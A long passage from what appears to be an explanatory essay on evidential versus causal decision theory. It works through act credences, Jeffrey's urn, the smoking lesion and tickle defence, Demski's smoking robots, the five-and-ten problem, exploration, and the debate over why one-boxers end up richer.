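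The order can change when neither option is better in every state. Suppose that there are two closed boxes, Left and Right, and that the player may take only one. If the predictor forecasts that she will take Left, it puts $100 in Left and leaves Right empty. If it forecasts Right, it puts $60 in Right and leaves Left empty. Its accuracy is again 0.9 for each choice. If *q* is now her credence that she will take Left, the CDT values are:

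Left: 100 × (0.1 + 0.8q) = 10 + 80q

Right: 60 × (0.9 − 0.8q) = 54 − 48q

Left is better when *q* is above 44/128, or about 0.34. A player who starts with a credence of 0.5 that she will take Left values Left at $50 and Right at $30. If this makes her more confident that she will take Left, the gap widens until she is certain of Left and values it at $90 and Right at $6. A player who starts at 0.2 values Left at $26 and Right at $44.40, and the same process leads her to Right. The two players have the same beliefs about the predictor and want the same thing, but they choose differently because they started with different expectations about their own choice. EDT values Left at $90 and Right at $54 for both of them.

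In 2002 Joyce claimed that act probabilities "wash out" of expected utility calculations under either theory, so nobody can use the likelihood of an act as a reason for doing it. They wash out of the CDT formula only in the sense that it has no term for them. If the player holds the predictor's accuracy fixed, her probability that the money is in Left still depends on *q*. Joyce is right that "I am likely to take Right, so I should take Right" is a bad argument. But the CDT player's reasoning is defensible because it includes an extra step, that the money is therefore probably in Right.

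People can also have more direct reasons for consulting their own forecasts. Bob, the rebel in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, might enjoy defying predictions, including his own. Liu and Price mention the opposite case, a person who does what she predicted in order to prove herself right. They point out that her reason is then her belief that she made the prediction, not the credence itself.

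So Spohn's argument works for EDT, and for CDT when one option is better in every state. In a case like Left and Right, the story includes no other way for a CDT player without act credences to estimate where the money is. One could take this as a reason to allow act credences, but it is also reasonable to see it as a weakness of CDT, since its advice depends on which option the player leaned toward at first.

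### What the thesis would do to Newcomb's problem

Levi thinks the strong thesis disqualifies Newcomb's problem. On his reading, the predictor's forecasts usually come true, so its reliability is the probability of each choice given each forecast. EDT requires the probability of each forecast given each choice. To get from one to the other, the player needs unconditional probabilities for the forecasts, and these, with the reliability, commit her to an act credence. Suppose 90% of each kind of forecast comes true and she thinks the two forecasts equally likely. Her probability of one-boxing is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If deliberation excludes act credences, she cannot accept this description of her situation.

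The obvious remedy is to state the accuracy as Neal does, so that the predictor is right with probability 0.9 given either choice. An EDT player then already has the numbers she needs. Levi could hardly object, because his preferred theory evaluates an act by the probabilities of its consequences given that act, and he accepts that its expected utilities equal those of EDT. On Neal's wording, one-boxing has the higher expected utility.

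A CDT player without act credences cannot assign a probability to the box being full, because that probability would imply an act credence. For example, if R = 0.9 and she thinks the box is 70% likely to be full, then 0.1 + 0.8*q* = 0.7, so *q*, her credence that she will one-box, is 0.75. But she doesn't need the probability in Newcomb's problem, since two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever the box contains. The two theories therefore still disagree about that problem even if the strong thesis is true. However, the thesis would leave CDT without advice in cases like Left and Right.

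### Jeffrey's late view

Richard Jeffrey, whose 1965 book *The Logic of Decision* is the source of EDT, changed his mind about Newcomb's problem several times. For a while he accepted it as a real decision and thought two-boxing was correct. In the late chapter *Decision* he argues that it is not a decision.

His initial complaint is that the story supplies too many probabilities. Let *u* be the probability that the box is full given one-boxing, *v* the probability that it is full given two-boxing, and *w* the probability that she one-boxes given that it is full. These three numbers are enough to fix her act credence:

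Pr(one-box) / Pr(two-box) = (v × w) / (u × (1 − w))

With u = 0.9, v = 0.1 and w = 0.9, the ratio is 1, so she must think it 50% likely that she will one-box. If w = 0.99, the ratio is 11 and she must think it about 92% likely. But deciding moves this probability close to 0 or 1, so she cannot decide and also keep all three numbers. As Jeffrey observes, an ordinary decision problem gives only the probabilities of the outcomes given the acts, and *w* can change as the player makes up her mind. Neal's version of Newcomb's problem also has this form, so the complaint does not apply to it.

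Jeffrey's deeper objection is that *u* and *v* may change as the player becomes surer of what she will do. In an ordinary decision, he holds, the probability of each state given each act stays constant as she does so. He calls this rigidity. For example, somebody deciding whether to take an umbrella does not change her mind about how well umbrellas work as she becomes more confident that she will take one. But in Newcomb's problem, the choice and the forecast match because some hidden state of the player influences both. The probabilities given the hidden state are constant, but those given the act need not be.

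He illustrates this with an urn. The urn contains tickets marked "one box" and "two boxes" in an unknown proportion. The player's choice is a draw from the urn, and the forecast is a separate draw from the same urn. If she initially thinks every proportion equally likely, drawing "one box" suggests that the urn contains many such tickets, and the box is full with probability 2/3 given one-boxing and 1/3 given two-boxing. As she deliberates, she finds out what the urn is like. Let *x* be the proportion of "one box" tickets, and suppose that after a time *t* her probability density over *x* is proportional to xᵗ. Then:

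Pr(one-box) = (t + 1)/(t + 2)

Pr(full | one-box) = (t + 2)/(t + 3)

Pr(full | two-box) = (t + 1)/(t + 3)

The difference between the last two is 1/(t + 3), so her choice provides less and less evidence about the forecast:

| t | Her credence that she will one-box | Difference in the probability that the box is full | Better choice under EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.333 | One box |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.091 | One box |
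| 98 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | One box |
| 998 | 0.999 | 0.000999 | Two boxes |

With the standard prizes, EDT favours one-boxing only while the difference is above 0.001. Jeffrey measures *t* in thousandths of a minute, so the player comes to prefer two-boxing after about a minute. The same happens if she becomes increasingly confident that she will two-box.

The calculation is correct, but the urn violates Neal's condition that the predictor's accuracy stay at R for each choice, given everything the player knows. At t = 98, the predictor would be right about 99% of the time if she one-boxed and about 2% of the time if she two-boxed, because it knows only her general inclination, which by then she knows too. A predictor that could also foresee when she would act against her inclination would not lose accuracy this way. In the extreme version of Jeffrey's model, every ticket in the urn is the same,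 and one-boxing remains better under EDT until the moment of decision. He finds this "very hard to swallow as a real possibility", but a predictor that works out how her reasoning will end comes close to it.

Jeffrey's other reason for denying that these are decisions comes from a real hypothesis that resembles the smoking lesion. In the 1950s, the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. In Jeffrey's version, a smoker with the bad form of the gene has a 0.9 probability of continuing to smoke, and one with the good form has a 0.5 probability. A smoker who thinks it 30% likely that she has the bad form therefore has a credence of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62 that she will continue. Jeffrey says that her gene has already committed her to one set of odds or the other, and that she is trying to discover how her mind "is already made up".

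But he concedes that this may be equally true of ordinary deliberation, which weakens his case. Suppose the gene influenced smoking in the same way but had no effect on cancer. The smoker would then face an ordinary decision about a habit, with the same odds of continuing. If she can make that decision, she can make the one in Fisher's story, because the gene's effect on her lungs doesn't change how she makes up her mind.

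### Joyce's reply and the evidence a player creates

Joyce replied to Jeffrey in 2007 that a deliberating player creates her own evidence about what she will do. The idea comes partly from David Velleman, who argued that people have "epistemic freedom" about beliefs that make themselves true. If believing that you will do something would lead you to do it, and believing that you won't would lead you not to, either belief will fit the evidence once you have adopted it. Joyce thinks beliefs about one's own decisions are like this. He also assumes that a person who sees an act as under her control is certain that she will perform it if she decides to.

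On his account, a player's confidence that she will choose an act rises or falls as the act looks more or less desirable to her, and she has decided when she becomes certain. Suppose that 80% of people like her take one box, so she starts with a credence of 0.8 that she will too. With R = 0.9, the box is full with probability 0.74, so under CDT one-boxing is worth $740,000 and two-boxing $741,000. Two-boxing looks better, so her credence that she will one-box falls towards zero. When she decides on two boxes, the values are $100,000 and $101,000. It is not irrational for her to ignore the 80% figure, because her decision is better evidence of what she will do.

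Joyce holds that a deliberating person can "legitimately ignore any evidence she might possess about what she is likely to do", which he calls the evidential autonomy thesis. He therefore rejects Levi's ban on act credences and thinks they are necessary to explain how deliberation causes action, though not to justify the choice. Fernandes, in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, classes him with Velleman and Jenann Ismael as philosophers who identify decisions with beliefs that evidence does not constrain.

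Liu and Price object that self-confirmation alone cannot explain this freedom. If a coin has "heads came up" printed on its heads side and "tails came up" on its tails side, the visible sentence is true after every toss, but that is no reason to ignore evidence that the coin is biased. Their own explanation uses what Richard Moran calls transparency. If somebody asks whether you believe that it is raining, you consider the weather, not your own mind. Likewise, if you ask yourself what you are going to do now, you normally answer by considering what would be best to do. While you do that, you are not trying to estimate your choice from statistics.

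This leads Liu and Price to regard the dispute between Joyce and Levi as largely verbal. Both accept that a person gradually forms an intention and that past evidence about her does not settle it. Joyce calls the unfinished intention a belief, while Levi and Ramsey reserve that word for states that respond to evidence in the usual way. This explains well why the two sides talk past each other, but Left and Right shows that the choice of words can have consequences. A CDT player can use her unfinished intention to estimate where the money is if it is a credence, but not if it is only an intention.

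Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, adds two cases that limit how far a person can set aside evidence about herself. One person wants to run a marathon but has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions. Another will certainly do the training but can run only if she wins a place in a lottery, and her chance of winning is 30%. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. Vavova thinks the first person would be mistaken to view her chances as the second does, since sticking to the training is up to her. The first person's record still matters, because it can show her that she needs help to succeed. But taking one box or two requires no stamina, so a record of broken resolutions is of little use to a player in Newcomb's problem.

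Spohn later combined CDT with a model in which the player's decision is an event with causes and effects. He illustrates it with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a scientist will pay you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin at noon the next day. Your decision tonight causes both the scientist's reading of your mind and your drinking tomorrow, so Spohn thinks you should decide to drink and then do so. In his version of Newcomb's problem, the player's decision also causes both the forecast and her later choice, and CDT recommends one-boxing. This recommendation relies on his view that she had already decided before the forecast, which he admits may be the weak part of his account.

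Joyce's thesis leaves the conflict between EDT and CDT intact as long as it covers only evidence about which act the player will choose. The 80% figure is evidence of that kind, but the predictor's accuracy is not, because it concerns what each choice would indicate about the box, however likely she is to make it. Joyce also quotes Huw Price's stronger claim that people treat their free actions as "probabilistically independent of everything except their effects". If the player treated her choice this way, she would consider the box equally likely to be full whichever choice she made, and she would take both boxes under EDT as well.

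The stronger claim is hard to accept for a player who knows the predictor's record. The earlier players also deliberated and regarded their choices as free, and the predictor was still right for 90% of those who took one box and 90% of those who took two. So her own deliberation gives her no reason to expect it to do worse with her. To expect that, she would need evidence about herself that the earlier players did not have.

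## The smoker who knows how she decides

The smoking lesion is a Newcomb-like case without a predictor. A lesion causes people to love smoking and usually also causes a fatal cancer. Smoking itself is harmless, and the player cannot observe whether she has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares, who credit the case to the philosopher Brian Skyrms (1980), give it the same stakes as Newcomb's problem. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the player, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. The cancer develops in 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it.

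What she should do under EDT depends on what she knows about her own mind. Suppose that the lesion influences smoking only by producing an urge, and that a survey of 200 people finds the following:

| | Smokers | Smokers with the lesion | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people with the urge | 90 | 72 | 10 | 8 |
| 100 people without it | 20 | 2 | 80 | 8 |
| All 200 | 110 | 74 (67%) | 90 | 16 (18%) |

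In the bottom row, smoking is strong evidence of the lesion. But the lesion rate is 80% among people with the urge and 10% among people without it, whether or not they smoke. Once you know whether someone has the urge, learning that she smokes gives you no further evidence about the lesion, so the urge screens off smoking from the lesion.

The chance of cancer is 0.01 + 0.98 × the chance of the lesion, so the EDT values are:

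| What the player knows | Chance of the lesion if she smokes | Chance if she abstains | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the totals | 67% | 18% | $331,700 | $815,800 |
| Also that she has the urge | 80% | 80% | $207,000 | $206,000 |

A player who knows only the totals abstains, but one who knows she has the urge smokes, even though the urge is bad news about her health. Under CDT the chance of the lesion is the same for both acts, so smoking is worth $1,000 more than abstaining in either row.

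The person in the first row is strange because she values smoking at $1,000 and uses that figure in her calculation, yet has not noticed that she wants to smoke. The usual version of the case relies on this ignorance without explaining it.

### The tickle defence

In the early 1980s, Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued that a sophisticated EDT player would not be ignorant in this way, so she would smoke, an argument known as the tickle defence. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) explains the name with the example of a player who feels a tickle in her little finger whenever the million is in the closed box. Once she has checked for the tickle, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box.

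Few decisions come with a tickle, but Eells thought that a rational player always has a substitute, her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. This is the "metatickle". He assumed that a hidden cause such as the lesion can lead a rational person to smoke only by giving her beliefs and desires that make smoking look best, and that she believes this about herself. If she knows her beliefs and desires, she already knows everything through which the lesion could have influenced her. With T for this knowledge, S for the lesion and A for her act:

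Pr(S | A & T) = Pr(S | T)

The EDT formula then uses the same probability of the lesion for both acts, so EDT agrees with CDT. Jeffrey added that the beliefs and desires that matter are the ones she has at the end of deliberation, because she acts on those.

The defence fails if the lesion also influences her choice other than through the urge, perhaps by weakening her self-control. Suppose that 76 of the 80 people who have both the urge and the lesion smoke, but only 14 of the 20 who have the urge without the lesion. There are still 90 smokers among the 100 people with the urge, but now 84% of them have the lesion, compared with 40% of the non-smokers. Under EDT, a player who knows that she has the urge then values smoking at about $163,000 and abstaining at $598,000, so she abstains. To restore the defence, she would also have to know how much self-control she has.

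David Lewis accepted that the defence works for a fully rational player, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. He objected that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational, whether because something besides their beliefs and desires may influence their choices or because they may be unable to tell how strong those beliefs and desires are. Huttegger replies that every theory of rational choice is demanding, including CDT, since working out all the relevant causes may be just as hard. He wants to compare the best version of each theory, which calls for an ideal player. But a smoker could still be unable to tell what she desires, and she would give up a harmless pleasure if she followed EDT, so Lewis's objection holds against anyone who recommends EDT to everybody.

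The defence also creates a problem for people who like EDT because it recommends one-boxing. If the player's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires screens off her choice from the forecast, EDT recommends taking both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares use commitments to distinguish the two cases. A CDT player would bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor examines her, because that would cause the predictor to fill the box. She would refuse to bind herself never to smoke, even before the cancer has spread, because the promise would do nothing for her health. The forecast depends on how she is going to choose and the lesion doesn't, so self-knowledge could screen off the lesion and leave the forecast as informative as before. Neal's condition that the predictor's accuracy stays the same given everything the player knows in effect rules out a metatickle.

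### Deliberation that gets stuck

Skyrms doubted that an EDT player would always finish deliberating, as the player Eells and Jeffrey described has done. He modelled deliberation in Newcomb's problem by assuming that the player's credence in an act rises as long as that act has the higher expected value. He also assumed, in agreement with Eells and Jeffrey, that her choice gives her less and less evidence about the box as she becomes certain of what she will do.

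Jeffrey's urn is an example. Once the player is about 99.9% sure that she will one-box, the million is only 0.001 more likely given one-boxing than given two-boxing, and the two acts are worth the same under EDT. If she becomes surer, two-boxing looks better and her confidence falls. If she becomes less sure, one-boxing looks better and her confidence rises. She therefore stays at about 99.9%, in Skyrms's words "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She ends up certain of two-boxing only if she starts out more than about 99.9% sure of it.

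When the agent in Newcomb's problem is stuck, EDT permits either act, while CDT still rules out one-boxing. The smoker's deliberation has the same structure, with abstaining in place of one-boxing, so under Skyrms's assumptions she too may end up almost sure that she will abstain.

Eells answered by adding a pressure to decide. He argued that a player who needs to act soon will avoid indecision late in her deliberation and settle on two boxes. Huttegger objects that this urgency isn't part of her preferences, so Eells has proposed a new theory instead of defending EDT. Huttegger adds that it's unclear why urgency would push her toward two boxes rather than one.

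Huttegger argues that the player should not stop thinking just because the two acts have the same value. Her choice is still evidence about the box, so she still has something to learn about herself. Suppose further reflection lowers the difference in probability from 0.001 to 0.0009. One-boxing is then worth $100 less than two-boxing, and she starts to move away from the point where she was stuck. He replaces Skyrms's second assumption with the requirement that the difference keeps shrinking until it is zero, whatever she currently expects to do. Under this requirement, and with Skyrms's rule for changing her credence, she always ends up certain of two-boxing, even if she leaned toward one-boxing for a while.

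This rescues the defence for a player who expects reflection to uncover everything her choice could reveal. Huttegger grants that a player can reasonably believe otherwise, for instance if she thinks the predictor knows more about how she decides than she does. He says such a player does not regard herself as acting with "integrity", because she believes that something other than her beliefs, desires and decision rule affects what she does.

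Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, makes a similar distinction by a different method. Like Aaronson's, his predictor fills the closed box with probability p when it assigns probability p to the player taking one box. The player should expect to do better with two boxes if she does not think the predictor knows more about her than she does, and with one if she thinks its extra data make it nearly omniscient about her. So an EDT player needs a view about how much of her own decision-making is hidden from her.

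### A player who knows that she follows EDT

The tickle defence concerns a player's knowledge of her desires. She may also know which rule she uses to choose, and this causes more trouble for the smoking lesion problem. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Abram Demski calls the usual version ill-posed. That version assumes that people with the lesion are more likely to smoke. But if they all follow EDT and believe the story, none of them smokes, so the lesion cannot affect who smokes.

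The survey must therefore describe people who choose in some other way. A figure that is accurate for the public need not apply to the player, just as it need not apply to the philosophy student Cassandra interviewed. People who follow EDT and have the same beliefs and desires make the same choice whether or not they have the lesion. If the player knows this, her smoking is no evidence about whether she has the lesion, so under EDT she smokes. Everyone like her also smokes, so there is again no correlation between smoking and the lesion among them. The blog post *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* describes how its author had used the case as an example of EDT giving the wrong answer, then decided on reflection to look for a different one.

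One can try to restore the correlation by supposing that the lesion causes slips. Suppose that every EDT player decides to abstain, but that 5% of those with the lesion and 1% of those without it light a cigarette anyway. In the surveyed population, 45% of people have the lesion. The probabilities are then:

Pr(lesion | smokes) = (0.45 × 0.05) / (0.45 × 0.05 + 0.55 × 0.01) = 0.80

Pr(lesion | abstains) = (0.45 × 0.95) / (0.45 × 0.95 + 0.55 × 0.99) = 0.44

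If the player's options are to smoke and to abstain, EDT favours abstaining by a wide margin. But all the smokers in this calculation smoked by a slip, without deciding to. The player is wondering what to decide, and since everyone who follows EDT decides alike, her decision is no evidence about the lesion. Slips therefore preserve the problem only if she cannot tell a slip from a choice.

A lesion that acts on the decision procedure can give a consistent problem on which EDT and CDT disagree, but only in one form. If the lesion makes people more likely to follow CDT, a player who knows that she follows EDT already knows that she is less likely to have it, and her act gives her no further evidence. Suppose instead that in 10% of carriers the lesion corrupts the EDT calculation, so that the answer always comes out as "smoke", and that nobody can tell from the inside whether this has happened.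 If everyone whose calculation is sound abstains, a player who smokes certainly has the lesion, while one who abstains has it with probability 0.405/0.955, or 42%. Under EDT she therefore abstains whenever her calculation is sound, which fits the assumption. Under CDT she smokes, because smoking is harmless. However, this version requires the player to treat one possible result of her own reasoning as a symptom.

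A third possibility is that she does not know what she wants. Soares and Levinstein (2017) say in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that the smoking lesion requires this ignorance. For this reason and because of the tickle defence, they instead use a blackmail case with the same structure as Evidential Blackmail, but with termites in the player's house instead of the scandal. However well a player knows her own desires, once she has the letter she can be sure that if she pays, she has no termites.

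Demski does not think the blackmail case settles the matter against EDT. A player can follow an updateless policy, choosing a plan by its value before any letter arrives, and refusing to pay is then better under EDT as well. He wanted a case in which CDT gives the right answer and even updateless EDT does not.

### The smoking robots

Demski's repaired version is about robots. Each has one module that holds its beliefs and another that combines those beliefs with its desires to pick an act. The tickle defence is blocked because the belief module has no access to the robot's desires or to the workings of the other module, so the robot can learn what it desires only from its own acts.

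Half of the robots are smoke-lovers, for whom smoking is worth 10. For the others it is worth −1, because of the expense. A hunter has a list of serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether it smokes or not. Every robot values its own destruction at −100. The robots know all this, but they can't see the list.

| | If the hunter destroys it | If the hunter spares it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | 10 |
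| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot abstains | −100 | 0 |

The robots follow EDT, except that each picks an act at random, say, 1% of the time. If all the smoke-lovers smoked, smoking would be almost conclusive evidence of being on the list. A smoke-lover would then value smoking at about −90 and abstaining at about 0, so it would stop. If none of them smoked except at random, smoking would be no evidence of being on the list. A smoke-lover would then value smoking at 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = −40 and abstaining at −50, so it would start.

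The only stable pattern lies between these two. A commenter on the post worked out that smoke-lovers must smoke about one and a half times as often as the random trials alone would make them. With 1% trials, smoke-lovers smoke about 1.5% of the time and the other robots 1%. Smoke-lovers then make up 1.5 of every 2.5 robots that smoke, so a robot that smokes has a 60% chance of being on the list. A smoke-lover's expected value for smoking is 0.6 × (−90) + 0.4 × 10 = −50, the same as for abstaining.

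The hunter destroys every smoke-lover anyway, so the EDT robots give up 10 almost every time and get nothing for it. CDT smoke-lovers would always smoke. According to Demski, choosing a policy in advance does not help the EDT robots, because they have no earlier, less informed point of view from which they could usefully choose one.

Another commenter, Johannes Treutlein, replied that the same kind of ignorance can be turned against CDT. In his version, smoking makes a smoke-lover happy but terribly sick afterwards, so it is worth 10 if the hunter is about to destroy the robot and −90 if not. Other robots value smoking at −100, abstaining is worth 0 to every robot, and no robot minds being destroyed. A CDT smoke-lover that thinks it is 50% likely to be on the list values smoking at −40 and abstains. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that only smoke-lovers would smoke, so if it smokes, it is on the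 list and smoking is worth 10. It smokes and gets 10, because the hunter does come for every smoke-lover.

A third commenter defended the CDT robot with a story about an enchanted sword that rewards good people and torments evil ones. Someone who does not know which she is, and thinks most people are evil, is sensible to leave the sword alone. A human might notice a warm feeling at the thought of wielding it and conclude that she is good, but that feeling is a tickle, and the robots have none. This is a fair defence of the CDT robot's caution. But a robot whose beliefs leave out the desires it acts on has information that it isn't using, and in Treutlein's case that leaves the CDT robot 10 worse off.

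Treutlein thinks the trouble comes from an inconsistency in how the robots calculate. A smoke-lover counts the possibility that it is not a smoke-lover, but values that possibility with a smoke-lover's desires. If it used the other robots' desires for that possibility, both kinds of robot would do the same calculation and act the same way, so their acts would be no evidence of what they like. With Demski's original payoffs, smoking is then worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and abstaining −50, so every robot smokes. This removes the conflict between the theories, but it does so by making the robots that dislike smoking smoke too.

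Demski suggested a rule that gives the smoke-lover's answer in both versions. For each act, the robot works out how likely it is to be a smoke-lover given that act, then holds this probability fixed while comparing the act with its alternative. He admitted that the rule seemed ad hoc, and his argument for it assumes that smoking is good evidence of being a smoke-lover, which is true only if the robots follow the rule.

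He also admits that robots built like this are "simply a bad agent design", although he thinks they may roughly model how little people know about their own values. The steelman shows that a coherent version of the smoking lesion exists, but it is weaker evidence against EDT than he hoped, because the ignorance that makes the case work can mislead a CDT player too.

### Programs that can read their own code

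A computer program can have the opposite problem of having too much information about itself. If it can work out from its code that it will take act A, it gives every other act probability zero. The EDT value of each of those other acts is then 0/0, as it was for a player certain of her response to an open box.

Yudkowsky and Soares adopt the usual rule that EDT ignores acts of probability zero. The calculation then always gives an answer, but the answer can be any available act. A player who is certain that she will two-box has only that act to consider, so she two-boxes. If she is certain that she will take $5 when she could have $10, she takes the $5. In both cases her belief about what she would do was true, so she has no reason to correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares interpret the tickle defence as a way of setting up the player's beliefs so that her credence in one-boxing falls to zero,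 leaving only two-boxing.

Hoang keeps the EDT formula but rules out the certainty. He treats a player as two systems, one that estimates and one that decides, and argues that the first can't be certain what the second will do. Even after a careful inspection, the deciding system might change slightly before it runs. Every act therefore has a probability above zero, so all the values are defined.

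But he also proves that a predictor can exploit this uncertainty. Suppose there are two closed boxes, and a predictor who knows the estimating system's credences puts a prize in the first box that, according to those credences, the deciding system has at most a 50% chance of choosing. If the estimating system expects the deciding system to choose the left box with probability 0.7, it can work out that the prize is on the right, so it thinks the deciding system is 70% likely to choose an empty box. No credences bring this probability below 50%, and with *n* boxes and a threshold of 1/*n* it is never below 1 − 1/*n*. Hoang concludes that a decision procedure may often do what its own estimates favour, but that none can guarantee it.

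### The five-and-ten problem

The worst case for programs arises even without a predictor or a lesion. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own code and the rules of the game. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. With enough time to search, it takes the $5, even though it would seem certain to take the $10.

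The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. For any statement P, if you can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then you can prove P. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that there is a proof of P. The program finds it, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the program gets $5. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false first part counts as true, and the program does not take the $10.
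3. So a proof of P would make P true, and the program can prove this by reading its own code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the program can prove P. It does so, and takes the $5.

The program treats "if I take the $10 I get $0" as information about what the $10 is worth, but the statement is true only because the program doesn't take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of this statement spurious. More reasoning doesn't help, because the proof is valid and the program's own behaviour makes its conclusion true.

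Some changes to the program avoid the trap in simple cases. It could search for proofs about the two acts, starting with the shortest, and take whichever act they favour. It would quickly prove the obvious facts and take the $10. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the world becomes harder to predict. If the game has equivalent but more complicated rules, the program may reach the spurious proof first.

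A little uncertainty is not enough either. A program that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the same argument for the case where it does. If the program is uncertain about its own hardware, the value of each action is defined but may be absurd. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a machine that would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster, since it would then be malfunctioning, so it always goes left. The smoker who treats a decision to smoke as a sign that her calculation was corrupted reasons the same way.

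### Forced exploration

A program can get realistic estimates for acts it wouldn't otherwise choose by occasionally trying them. Researchers call this epsilon-exploration, where epsilon is the small probability of a random act. The program must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it would treat those occasions as a separate kind of situation and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule that makes a program do something else whenever it becomes too sure of its next act.

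A program that plays the five-and-ten problem many times will then sometimes pick up the $10, find that it is worth $10, and learn to prefer it. It still has to take the $5 occasionally, which loses little when the stakes are small. Trying dangerous acts could do much more harm.

Exploration can also mislead, because an act done at random may have different consequences from the same act done as a habit. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read her source code. Stealing might benefit her if she does it rarely and unpredictably, since the interviewer may not foresee it or may not think a single anomaly worth punishing. If she stole regularly, she would lose the job.

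A version of Newcomb's problem with a program that explores is underspecified unless we know whether the predictor can foresee the program's random choices. Suppose the program plays many rounds and explores 1% of the time, and the predictor can read its code but can't foresee the random draws. The predictor then fills the box according to the program's ordinary choice. If the program ordinarily one-boxes, it gets $1,000,000, and when it explores two-boxing it gets $1,001,000. It learns that two-boxing pays more and switches. The predictor now leaves the box empty, so two-boxing yields $1,000 and the occasional one-boxing yields nothing. The program therefore keeps two-boxing. If the predictor could also foresee the draws, exploratory two-boxing would have yielded only $1,000, and the program would have kept one-boxing.

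The five-and-ten problem is nevertheless well specified. Anyone outside it can put in one program after another and see that those that take the $10 end up with $10. Demski and Garrabrant observe that a program inside the problem can't do this, because it only ever does one thing and has to reason about the alternative. People somehow still choose well. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may make the silly prediction that she would have to be blind to take the $5, but she still takes the $10.

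CDT and FDT avoid the division by zero by replacing conditional probabilities with an imagined intervention. The player sets her act, or under FDT the output of her decision procedure, to each possible value and works out what would follow. This requires a model of what depends on what. For ordinary causes, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on Judea Pearl's methods for inferring such a model from observation and experiment. For FDT, the model must also cover what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a method for working this out perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

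## The prize that depends on which theory a player uses

One-boxers usually leave Newcomb's problem with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000, so one-boxers ask why two-boxers, if they are so rational, aren't rich. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, answered that the predictor rewards people whom it expects to choose irrationally. If someone who is good at predicting behaviour does this, "irrationality will be richly rewarded". On this view, the winnings are no evidence that one-boxing is rational.

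Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, agrees that the riches were "reserved for the irrational". He says two-boxers never had a choice about whether to get a million, because there was no million in the box when they chose. He calls the prize a "pre-reward" because choosing one box does not cause it.

Everyone accepts that a situation can reward irrationality. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* gives the example of a demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone who reasons better than some low minimum. People in that world would be better off reasoning badly, but this doesn't make bad reasoning rational. One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether Newcomb's predictor is relevantly like the demon.

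### Opportunities and choices

Suppose that 100 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers play, and that R = 0.9. The closed box is full for 90 of the one-boxers and 10 of the two-boxers, so the one-boxers get $800,000 more from it on average. Each two-boxer also collects the $1,000 in the open box, which reduces the gap to $799,000. A two-boxer attributes the $800,000 to the players' opportunities and only the $1,000 to their choices. Wells develops this reply in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishing between doing well because of your opportunities and doing well because of your decisions.

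One-boxers can object that the full boxes were not luck, because the predictor filled them in response to the choices it foresaw. Ahmed bases a different objection on examples that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced into the debate about free will. In a typical one, Black wants Jones to vote a certain way and will interfere if he foresees that Jones won't. Jones votes that way for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Many people conclude that Jones could not have voted differently.

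But two-boxers work out what a player could have won by holding the forecast fixed. If we do the same for Jones, Black has already forecast that Jones will vote the way Black wants and isn't going to interfere, so Jones could have voted differently. Ahmed argues that anyone who relies on the defence from opportunities has to accept that certain opportunities exist in Frankfurt's examples. Two-boxers can therefore keep using the defence if they accept that Jones had an alternative, but not if they think he had none.

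Wells also uses the argument from winnings against EDT. He describes a problem in which, he claims, EDT players end up poorer than CDT players although both have the same opportunities. *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* argues in reply that his example can mean any of four different problems, and that EDT players do at least as well as CDT players in each. If that is right, Wells's example is incomplete in the same way that critics say Newcomb's problem is.

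Evidential Blackmail, where a researcher's message asks a stock-trading agent for $100 million, gives a clearer comparison. We can compare agents that face the same facts about the scandal:

| | No scandal (99.6% likely) | Scandal (0.4% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that would pay | Gets the message, loses $100 million | Gets no message, loses $150 million |
| Agent that would refuse | Gets no message, loses nothing | Gets the message, loses $150 million |

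When there is no scandal, the paying agent could have refused and lost nothing, so a defender of EDT can't blame the loss on a lack of opportunity. An updateless policy would avoid the loss, but an agent that follows one no longer decides by the EDT value of paying given that the message has arrived.

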